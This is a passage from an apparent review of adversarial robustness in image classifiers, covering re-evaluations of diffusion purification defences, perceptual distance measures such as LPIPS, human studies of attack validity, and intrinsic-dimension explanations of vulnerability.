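The generators that best preserved accuracy on clean images gave the least protection. As with Defense-GAN's longer searches, a model that reproduces its input faithfully probably also reproduces the adversarial change. The accuracies under attack are probably too high, because DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.4% under the same kind of attack to 70.6% under a stronger one.

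Later studies measured lower values for DiffPure, as the table shows for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. DiffPure's output depends on random numbers, and the results change greatly if the attack is tested with new random numbers instead of the ones it was designed for.

| Study | Random numbers in the test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | new | 70.6% |
| Two re-evaluations cited by Yuezhang and Wei | new | 46.8% and 45.8% |
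| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) | new | 56.0% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | new | 59.3% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | same | 23.7% |
| A further study cited by Yuezhang and Wei | same | 16.8% |

Yuezhang and Wei consider the result with the same random numbers to be the genuine robustness, which they measured at 29.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Their choice is reasonable for studying what the diffusion model does to an image, but in practice a defender can draw new random numbers for every image, and an attacker cannot know them in advance. The higher figures measure robustness in that setting, though they are upper bounds that a better attack could lower.

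Other diffusion defences also did worse in later tests. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a fall from 90.1% to 41.0% for one called GDMP. In a limited test of a diffusion defence, *Keep It Real* (2025) found an average accuracy of 28.1%, or 19.9% after adjusting for images that the classifier got wrong without an attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers less robust, although Nie and colleagues had reported the opposite.

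Stricter tests were common by 2026. *NADD* (2026) warns that DiffPure's original evaluation can overstate robust accuracy, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients and averages over the random numbers. An attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters outside standard image classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages. When attackers knew the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

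### Failed defences and the off-manifold explanation

The off-manifold explanation predicts that a classifier would resist attacks if a defence could return every attacked image to the correct place on the true manifold. No defence for photographs can do this, so a defence may fail because of the generator or the search even if the explanation is correct.

In the disc example, an exact projection removes the faint checkerboard and restores the correct answer. If the generator can also produce discs with a checkerboard a third as strong as the attack's, changing each pixel by only about 0.015, the closest output to the attacked image keeps that much of the checkerboard. With K = 0.1, a disc of radius 7 then scores about −0.15 instead of 1 and the classifier still labels it small, so the defence fails even though all the generator's errors are off the manifold.

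The misclassified digits in the GAN's range show that the classifier makes errors on images the GAN can produce, but they count against the off-manifold explanation only if they are also natural handwritten digits. They would be stronger evidence if people agreed that the projected images were natural and still matched their original labels.

A successful defence would not confirm the explanation either. Yuezhang and Wei found that, with fixed random numbers, DiffPure shrinks small differences between images. Purification reduced the L2 distance between versions of a photograph and their centre from about 1.0 to 0.24. Shrinking an adversarial perturbation to a quarter of its size makes it less likely to change the classifier's answer, regardless of where the manifold lies.

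They predicted robust accuracy for three ways of running the diffusion model by combining this average shrinkage of random noise with the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. The predictions were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The calculation needs no information about which changes leave the manifold.

The direction of a change may still affect how much it shrinks. In a simplified model with Gaussian data, each small denoising step multiplies a change by 1 − h/σ², where h is the step size and σ² is the data's variance in that direction. Changes in low-variance directions, which Yuezhang and Wei call off-manifold, shrink quickly, while those in high-variance directions mostly remain. When they followed a random change through a real diffusion model, it shrank quickly at first and more slowly later, as this account predicts. If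 they are right, purification offers little protection against on-manifold attacks. However, they define the manifold by how fast the model's learned density changes, so the experiment does not independently show where natural images lie.

### Diffusion models as stand-ins

Diffusion models usually cover the variety of the training data better than GANs, and they do not force images through a short latent code. A pixel-based diffusion model for CIFAR-10 starts from 3,072 random numbers, one for each pixel value, so its range is not confined to a lower-dimensional surface. Whether an image is in the range is therefore not a useful test, and researchers have to judge membership in the manifold by density or reconstruction error.

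Density is a poor test because real photographs differ so much in probability. Reconstruction error, the distance between an image and its purified version, is unlikely to reveal an attack at DiffPure's noise level because purification is too variable. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same clean photograph repeatedly with new random numbers, the results were typically about 3.3 from their average, three times the length of a typical attack. Changing the input slightly as well made almost no difference to this spread. If purification moves a clean image by 3.5, an attack of length 1.08 at right angles to that movement raises the distance only to about 3.7. Less noise would make the reconstruction more precise, but it would also leave more of the attack in place.

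Comparing whole groups of images is easier, but it does not predict robustness. Purification made attacked images more similar to clean ones, as measured by FID, but Yuezhang and Wei found no consistent relationship between FID and robust accuracy across methods and noise levels.

Robust accuracy is not a good measure of the diffusion model's quality. Nie and colleagues ran the same model with and without randomness in the denoising steps. A perfectly trained model would generate the same distribution of images either way, but robust accuracy was 70.6% with randomness and 39.9% without it. They attribute the difference partly to the randomness itself.

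Generated images can also help in training, where the model's errors matter less. Nie and colleagues list results for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same size. A 2021 classifier trained with generated images had a robust accuracy of 65.2%, while the best of three trained with extra real photographs had 62.7%. The training methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generated images. Of the several kinds of generator tried for the 2021 classifier, diffusion models worked best. A few unnatural pictures among many probably do little harm in training, whereas an attack on the latent code searches for those pictures.

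## Should staying on the manifold be judged by pixels or by perception?

Neither pixels nor perception alone is enough to judge whether a changed image is still on the manifold. Researchers mostly use both to measure how far an image has moved from a particular original, not whether it is a natural image. The usual limit on pixel changes for CIFAR-10 excludes harmless changes such as small shifts but allows some that make people see a different object. Perceptual distances allow more kinds of harmless change, but they are computed with neural networks that attacks can also fool, and they don't reliably predict what people notice in individual images.

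### Close, alike or natural

A changed image may be close to the original in pixel values, look the same as the original, or look like a natural photograph. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

| Changed image | Close in pixels | Looks like the original | Looks like a natural photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint patterned noise over a clear sky | yes | no | no |
| A cartoon moved sideways by one pixel | no | yes | no |
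| A realistic picture of something else | no | no | yes |

A pattern of plus and minus 8 brightness levels is within the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but it stands out against an even sky. It would be hard to see in gravel. A one-pixel shift exceeds the budget, as with the discs in the first section, although hardly anyone would notice it. The table uses a cartoon because a copy that people can't tell from a photograph must look like a photograph.

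An altered image that looks the same as the original almost certainly has the same correct label. The correct label may differ if the two images are only close in pixel values, or if the altered image only looks natural, since a natural-looking image may show anything.

### Comparing images by their features

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares how a neural network responds to two images. Each layer of an image classifier produces a short list of feature values at every position in the picture. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, then divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate. If φ(x) is the combined list for image x, the distance is

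d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

where the bars stand for ordinary L2 length. For example, suppose a layer has four positions and two features. At one position, the features are (3, 4) for the first image and (4, 3) for the second. Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart, and dividing by √4 leaves 0.14. If the second image had given (6, 8) instead, the distance at that position would be zero, because only the proportions between features count.

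The original version of LPIPS also gives each feature a weight learned from human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses the version without these weights and allows attacks to change an image in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original below a limit. The stronger of the paper's two attacks maximizes the classifier's loss minus a penalty that grows once the distance exceeds the limit.

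In a study to check the budget, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph and an attacked version of it, one after the other for a second each, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different. LPIPS based on AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different, and even LPIPS from an untrained network did better than L2 distance.

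That correlation compares averages for groups of attacked images, so it shows that LPIPS can rank types and strengths of attack by visibility, but not that it can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular image. The one-second display also makes the test easier for an attack to pass than an unhurried comparison.

### Training against a perceptual budget

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses these attacks to produce training images. At each step, a fast version of the attack searches for a high-loss image near the LPIPS limit, and the classifier learns to give it the original label. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against five attacks that PAT did not use in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "All five" is the share of images on which every attack failed.

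| Training | Unaltered | All five | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 0.5 |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 1.6 |
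| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 72.6 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 2.4 |

PAT more than doubled accuracy against all five attacks together. Almost all of its advantage over L2 training came from better accuracy against spatial distortion and recolouring, which change many pixel values by a lot without making the image look very different. LPIPS assigns similar distances to different kinds of attack that are about equally visible, so one moderate limit covers them all. A pixel budget would have to be very large to do the same.

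On CIFAR-10, PAT's gains were smaller against the best alternative, training directly on several kinds of attack. That alternative gave 21.4% accuracy against all of those attacks together and 84.0% on unaltered images. PAT with the classifier's own features gave 21.9% and 82.4%, in about a quarter of the training time and without training on any of those attacks. PAT with AlexNet raised accuracy against the attacks to 27.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 71.6%. No network was very accurate against the strongest LPIPS attack, so PAT makes classifiers robust to a wider range of changes, but not to every change within its own LPIPS bound.

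Later attacks also use perceptual scores as budgets. *DASH* (2025) combines several pixel-norm attacks and limits the result by LPIPS and other image-quality measures. It fooled classifiers more often than AdvAD, an attack designed for perceptual quality, and its images had better scores. But a better score does not necessarily mean a less visible change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which reports LPIPS and a similar measure, DISTS, treats a lower score as evidence of less measured distortion, but not that people cannot see the change.

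### When the measure can be fooled

LPIPS depends on the same kind of network that adversarial examples fool, so it is partly circular as a definition of a harmless change. The problem is clearest when the classifier being trained also supplies the distance. If an invisible pattern greatly changes the classifier's features, its LPIPS distance is large and it may fall outside the budget. The classifier could then appear more robust by becoming more sensitive, because fewer images would fall within the budget. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this in their tests by using a separate AlexNet and attacks that do not depend on LPIPS, but AlexNet has its own weaknesses.

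*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how easily attacks fool perceptual distances. Its test uses a distance to pick which of two images is more like a reference image, then checks the pick against people's choices. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack changes each pixel value of the reference by at most 4/255. The images come from NIGHTS, which contains synthetic pictures that differ in pose, shape and other ways, and BAPPS, which contains small patches of photographs with various distortions.

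| Distance | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without robust training | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim, tuned on people's choices | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS, an adversarially trained LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, not tuned on people's choices | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
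| Robust CLIP, tuned on people's choices | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

CLIP is a network that matches images with captions, and DreamSim combines three networks. The two robust versions of CLIP in the table come from different adversarial training methods. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it made the distance agree better with people's choices. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features that are meaningless to people.

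On BAPPS, however, even the best robust distance was wrong about 70% of the time under attack. BAPPS is probably the more relevant test for adversarial examples because it concerns distortions of the same picture rather than differences in content.

Attacks can also make the perceptual distance between very different images small. Croce and colleagues used perceptual distances to detect unsafe images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. After attacks that changed the images by up to 8/255, CLIP detected 4.2% of the unsafe images, compared with 75.0% for a robust version. An image can therefore look unchanged to a person but be closest, by perceptual distance, to pictures of something else.

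These tests use pixel budgets to measure how reliable perceptual distances are, so perception has not replaced pixels altogether. Guarantees for perceptual distances also use pixel budgets. LipSim uses a network that never increases distances, so an L2 change of 0.5 in the pixels can change its features by at most 0.5. This limits the effect of small pixel changes, but it doesn't guarantee that people would agree with the distance.

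*CLPIPS* (2026) retrains LPIPS on people's rankings of AI-generated images to better match human judgements. It notes that existing measures still don't fully match judgements by particular users or for particular tasks. A distance tuned to one task may be a poor definition of "looks the same" for another.

### Attacks without an original

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that an attack stay close to an existing image. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people but that a classifier labels differently than they do. Under this definition, human judgement determines which images count as natural.

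To find such images, they trained a GAN that takes a class label as input and searched its latent codes for images that a classifier mislabels. A second classifier, trained with the GAN, helped keep the images in the intended class. Five people then labelled each image or marked it as belonging to no class, and the majority vote counted as the correct label.

The first targets were two handwritten-digit classifiers with certified defences, which provide a proof that no pixel change below a certain size can alter the label of a given image. The majority agreed with the intended label for 86.6% of the images that fooled one classifier and 88.8% for the other. People therefore rejected the intended label for roughly one image in eight, compared with 0.4% for real MNIST digits. For the digit 1, agreement was only 48.3% and 57.3%.

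The images were less convincing as natural digits than as members of their class. When people saw one beside a real digit, they picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Pixel attacks that fooled the same classifiers about as often were easier to spot, at 88% to 93%. The certificates still hold because they cover only small changes to existing images.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial training quickly defended against this attack, because the GAN stays fixed while the classifier learns from the GAN's images. The paper's own generator is trained against the classifier, and it kept producing images that the classifier got wrong.

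Artificial data can avoid the need for raters. Kindermans and Staats generated each curve from a set of numbers, and after every change to those numbers they recalculated whether the curve crossed itself. Larger changes altered the true answer more often, so counting every changed prediction as an error would have exaggerated the attack's success. The curves that were still misclassified also tended to look ambiguous to people.

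Recent attacks edit photographs with diffusion models instead of generating digits. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). Each person rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one of six attacks. An attack counted as imperceptible only if the average rating of its images was within 0.2 of the average for the real photographs.

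| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
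| ACA | diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. The smallest gap was 1.1 points, for AdvPP, which rarely fooled the classifier. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which probably forced them to make larger changes than an ordinary network would have. The raters also knew that some images had been modified.

The raters judged whether an image had been edited, not what object it showed, so these results do not measure how often the attacks preserved the correct label. This matters especially for ACA, because Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

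Automatic scores agreed poorly with the human ratings. A Fréchet distance between groups of images, similar to FID, ranked Natural Color Fool best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of how people rated them. Among 15 measures that compare each image with its original, the most consistent rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.94 for LPIPS, because that figure came from averages over groups of images and from asking whether two pictures were the same.

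### What people see within a pixel budget

Small pixel changes do not always preserve the label either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned in the first section, which has 73.71% robust accuracy. They then examined the 2,629 test images it misclassified under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

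Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong label as the classifier, often because the attack had produced a recognizable object of the wrong class. The rest were ambiguous.

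The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images, far lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have correctly labelled every image the classifier got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Extrapolating separately from networks of different sizes also gives a predicted plateau in robust accuracy near 90%. Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

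The exact share of invalid images is uncertain because only three people took part, none of them outsiders. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that changing a few pixels can alter an object's apparent shape. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which small L2 changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs also misled people, so the problem is not limited to small images. A few clear cases, such as a horse that becomes something else, are enough to show that the perturbation budget does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

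Attacks with the same budget can also differ greatly in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed ten people images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and asked them to pick the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Everyone had to pick exactly half, so these figures compare the attacks with each other and do not measure how often people would notice a change unprompted.

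### Why attacks on robust networks look meaningful

Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise, but attacks on robust networks often look like parts of objects. The gradient is probably the reason. It gives the direction in pixel space that changes the classifier's output fastest, and in robust networks it tends to outline the object in the picture.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this by separating sensitivity along the manifold from sensitivity to changes that leave it. For a classifier output f, an image x and small random noise u, they compare the effect of the part of the noise that leaves the manifold, u_off, with the effect of all of it:

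ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

For very small noise, the change in output is the gradient multiplied by the noise. The ratio ρ then equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A network is therefore largely insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

Adversarial training discourages sensitivity to changes both along the manifold and off it. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but it can ignore off-manifold changes without losing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold's tangent directions with an autoencoder and tested CIFAR-10 networks with noise of a fixed size. Ordinary networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while on-manifold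 sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With very strong training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped with it.

This experiment supports a weaker claim than a small ρ would. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has 128 tangent directions and responds twice as strongly to noise along them as to equally large noise in the other 2,944. About 85% of its gradient's squared length still points off the manifold, because there are 23 times as many of those directions.

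Their theory also uses a narrower manifold than the set of natural images. They divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the pixels that are independent of it. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie along the "signal manifold". Changing the grass behind a dog to sand gives another natural photograph but moves the image off this manifold. Whether a change counts as on-manifold therefore depends on the classification task. The division may not exist when backgrounds give clues about the class.

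Srinivas and colleagues measured whether gradients look meaningful by using LPIPS to compare them with the score from a diffusion model. The similarity was highest at intermediate levels of robust training. But this is only indirect evidence about what people see, because the score covers the whole image, including the background, and LPIPS was designed to compare pictures, not gradients. A more direct test added the letter "A" to images of digits as a known distractor. Both the robust and the non-robust network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust one.

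This account fits Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images. A robust network ignores many meaningless patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that people also use. Such images were always within the pixel budget, but attacks on weaker networks could succeed without them.

### Choosing a test

A pixel budget is a better tool than a perceptual measure for comparing defences against small changes. Anyone can check whether an image is within 8/255 of another, and the answer won't change over time. A proof of robustness can also cover every image within the budget. LPIPS scores depend on the choice of network, and human ratings depend on the instructions, the viewing time and the raters. Collecting human ratings with Fazlija and colleagues' method also costs about £215 per attack.

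A pixel budget is a poor substitute for the manifold because the budget around a photograph contains unnatural images and leaves out almost all natural ones. A certificate can even guarantee a mistake. If a budget of 8/255 around a picture of a horse includes an image that people see as a dog, a classifier certified for the whole budget must label that image a horse.

A model also errs when it fails to respond to a real change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which an image changes greatly but the model keeps the same label. A model's confidence cannot replace human judgement here, since Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a network confidently accepts mostly look like noise to people.

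Perceptual distances are more useful for finding harmless changes that a pixel budget misses, provided that the test also includes attacks chosen without using the same distance. People need to check claims that an attack produces natural images or keeps the correct label, with a separate question for each. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing test images that an attack can make invalid, but their list comes from attacks on one network. Attacks on a more robust network could produce other deceptive images within the same budget, so people would have to check the images again.

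## Does the dimension of natural images explain adversarial vulnerability?

The dimension of natural images probably does not explain adversarial vulnerability by itself. Some researchers argue that data with a higher intrinsic dimension are easier to attack, but their theory concerns nearest-neighbour search, not neural networks. Others attribute vulnerability to the gap between the dimension of natural images and that of pixel space, but some classifiers can stay robust however large the gap is. A 2026 study argues instead that the set of images networks accept as a cat, for example, has a far higher dimension than the set people accept. Networks accept many images that look like noise to people, but the dimensions reported for the set networks accept depend heavily on how the researchers sampled it.

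### Are higher-dimensional data easier to attack?

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2016), Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues argued that such classifiers become easier to fool as the local dimension of the data rises. They developed the argument for similarity search in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020).

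The argument uses the same counting rule as the nearest-neighbour estimators. Around a query image, the number of stored images within a distance r grows as r^d. If the hundredth-closest image is at distance x, the closest is typically at about x × (1/100)^(1/d). To make the hundredth image the closest, an attacker has to move it towards the query by a share

1 − (1/100)^(1/d)

of its distance. This share is about 60% for d = 5, 16% for d = 26 and 10% for d = 43. In a high-dimensional set the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, so a small move changes their order.

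Amsaleg and colleagues stated that an attacker who exceeds this share is sure to succeed. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) shows that success is only probable, because the distances vary by chance. For d = 26, Furon's formula implies that a move of 16% succeeds about 37% of the time, and that a 90% success rate requires a move of about 23%. The formula closely matched six large datasets. The image datasets among them contained features computed from pictures, not raw pixels.

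These shares are fractions of the distance between images, which is large for photographs. If the hundredth neighbour is at an L2 distance of 10, 16% of that is 1.6, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Ordinary neural networks fail within that budget, so they must have some weakness that the theory does not cover.

Measurements on neural networks are scarce. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) trained six networks on four natural and seven medical image datasets. Each dataset had two classes and, in the main experiments, at most 1,750 training images. Within each group, datasets with a higher estimated dimension usually had a higher test error. But Konz and Mazurowski linked robustness to a different property, which they call label sharpness. For two classes, it is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two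 differently labelled images in a sample of 1,000. It was about 2.5 times as high for medical images, probably because a small tumour changes the label of a scan but hardly changes the picture.

They then attacked the networks in a single step with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. Across all 11 datasets, the damage from the attack correlated positively with label sharpness, at 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the network. Among the four natural datasets alone, the correlations were negative, between −0.36 and −0.42, though four datasets are too few to establish a trend. Label sharpness may therefore help explain why medical images are easier to attack, but it does not explain the differences between natural datasets.

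Konz and Mazurowski support the link with a theorem that gives a lower bound on robustness inversely proportional to label sharpness. The proof assumes that, with enough training data, the network's output changes no more steeply than the labels do. Their argument for this assumption covers only images on the manifold, but the theorem requires it to hold everywhere. The disc classifier from the first section shows why this matters. The weight K that it gives to checkerboard patterns doesn't affect its output on disc images, but a large K makes it very easy to fool.

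### Detecting attacks by local dimension

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) used local dimension to detect attacks. The idea was that an attacked image lies off the manifold, where the dimension estimated from its neighbours is unusually high.

The estimate rises because moving an image away from the surface containing its neighbours makes its distances to them more alike. An earlier section used an image whose three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, which gives an estimate of about 6 dimensions. If the image moves a distance of 1 at right angles to the surface, the distances become 1.28, 1.35 and 1.41, and the estimate rises to about 13, although the data have not changed. A move of 0.1 raises the estimate only from 6.1 to 6.2.

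Local dimension can therefore reveal an attack only if the attack moves the image about as far as the image's neighbours are from each other. A typical attack moves a photograph much less than that in pixel space. Detectors based on local dimension instead compare images by a network's internal features, which an attack can change much more.

Furon notes that later work scrutinised this kind of defence. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that the detector missed adversarial examples that the network labelled with high confidence, so local dimension was not a reliable sign of an attack. The failure is weak evidence about whether attacks leave the manifold, because the detector used distances between features, not the manifold itself.

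### The gap between d and D

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute vulnerability to the codimension, D − d, the number of directions that leave the manifold. They assume that each class lies on a manifold of fixed dimension. A robust classifier must be correct at every point within the perturbation budget ε of these manifolds. This region has all D dimensions, even if the manifold is a curve.

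They prove that balls of radius ε around a fixed number of training images fill a share of the tube that shrinks to zero as the codimension grows. Training a classifier to be right only inside those balls therefore doesn't constrain it in most of the tube. On CIFAR-10, the balls would miss most natural images even without a gap, because neighbouring photographs are much further apart than the radius of 0.5.

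Their results also show that a large gap is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier is correct throughout the tube if every point on the manifold is close enough to a training image. How close depends on ε and on the distance between the classes, but not on D. The number of training images this classifier needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, d, not with the gap.

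The gap can still matter for neural networks because of how they learn. Plain gradient descent changes the weights of a first layer that computes weighted sums of the pixels only in directions spanned by the training images. The weights keep their random starting values in all other directions, and an attack can exploit this. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves for two-layer networks that a larger gap makes attacks off the manifold easier without affecting accuracy on ordinary data.

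Photographs vary at least slightly in every direction of pixel space, so no weights are completely unconstrained. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* fits photographs better, because it defines off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little. Gradient descent converges slowly in these directions and may stop before the network has learned to use them properly. On this account, the training method causes some of the vulnerability, and a better method might reduce it without changing d or D.

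The gap argument depends on the dimension d at the scale of the attack, not on the nearest-neighbour estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10. At a noise level similar to a budget of 8/255, Guth and colleagues' results imply that the gap is still large on average but almost zero for highly textured images. If the gap were the main cause of vulnerability, these images should be much harder to attack than images of small objects on plain backgrounds.

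Experiments of this kind are rare. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers seldom test the assumptions behind explanations based on high-dimensional geometry. *Explaining the Role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* does connect dimension to the effects of training. It reports that vision networks have a low intrinsic dimension in their early layers, which favours off-manifold adversarial examples, and that training on such examples improves robustness. But Schulte and Rügamer consider dimension estimates taken from inside networks, as these are, unreliable.

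### The images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues look at the network instead of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence (over 90% for CIFAR-10). They propose that this set has so many dimensions that it passes close to every possible image. A small change would then always be enough to make the network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat.

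To sample the set, they start from an image with random pixel values. They change it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the network's confidence in the chosen class fastest, and stop when the confidence reaches the threshold. They repeat this up to a million times.

They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. One is TwoNN, which they treat as a lower bound because it underestimates high dimensions. The other is the participation ratio, which describes how evenly the samples spread over straight directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

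PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the variance is the same in m directions and zero in the rest, PR equals m. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a PR of 6²/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. PR does not account for curvature, so it can differ greatly from the intrinsic dimension.

The table shows the main results. The two rows for pure noise, which are not from the study, give the ratio expected for a million images of independent random pixel values. This ratio is slightly below D because the sample is finite.

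| Images | D | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 24 |
| Accepted by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | – |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Pure noise | 3,072 | 3,063 | – |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Accepted by an ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |
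| Pure noise | 150,528 | about 131,000 | – |

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people exponential, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including the one by Bartoldson and colleagues. Networks with higher robust accuracy did have lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them for that. The average squared L2 distance from a random image to the set also grew as the dimension fell, from close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones.

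Both patterns also appeared in ImageNet networks. For CLIP, the set of images confidently matched with a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" had roughly 135,000 dimensions. The same procedure also found images that CLIP confidently matched with a meaningless string of letters. All the images sampled for CLIP looked like noise.

For the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few samples were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer, the classes with the lowest participation ratios. But the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of natural images hardly better than chance.

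### A simple model of the distances

A simple model shows why dimension might affect robustness. It treats the accepted set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a pixel space whose values run from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical length of the ellipsoid's axes, and the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6). The first term comes from the directions that the ellipsoid lacks. Two independent random values differ by 1/6 on average after squaring, and nothing in the set can make up for the difference in those directions.

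If R is large enough, d = 3,060 gives a squared distance of 12/6 = 2, or an L2 distance of 1.4, which is slightly less than the length of an attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255. With d = 250, the squared distance is 470, or an L2 distance of about 22.

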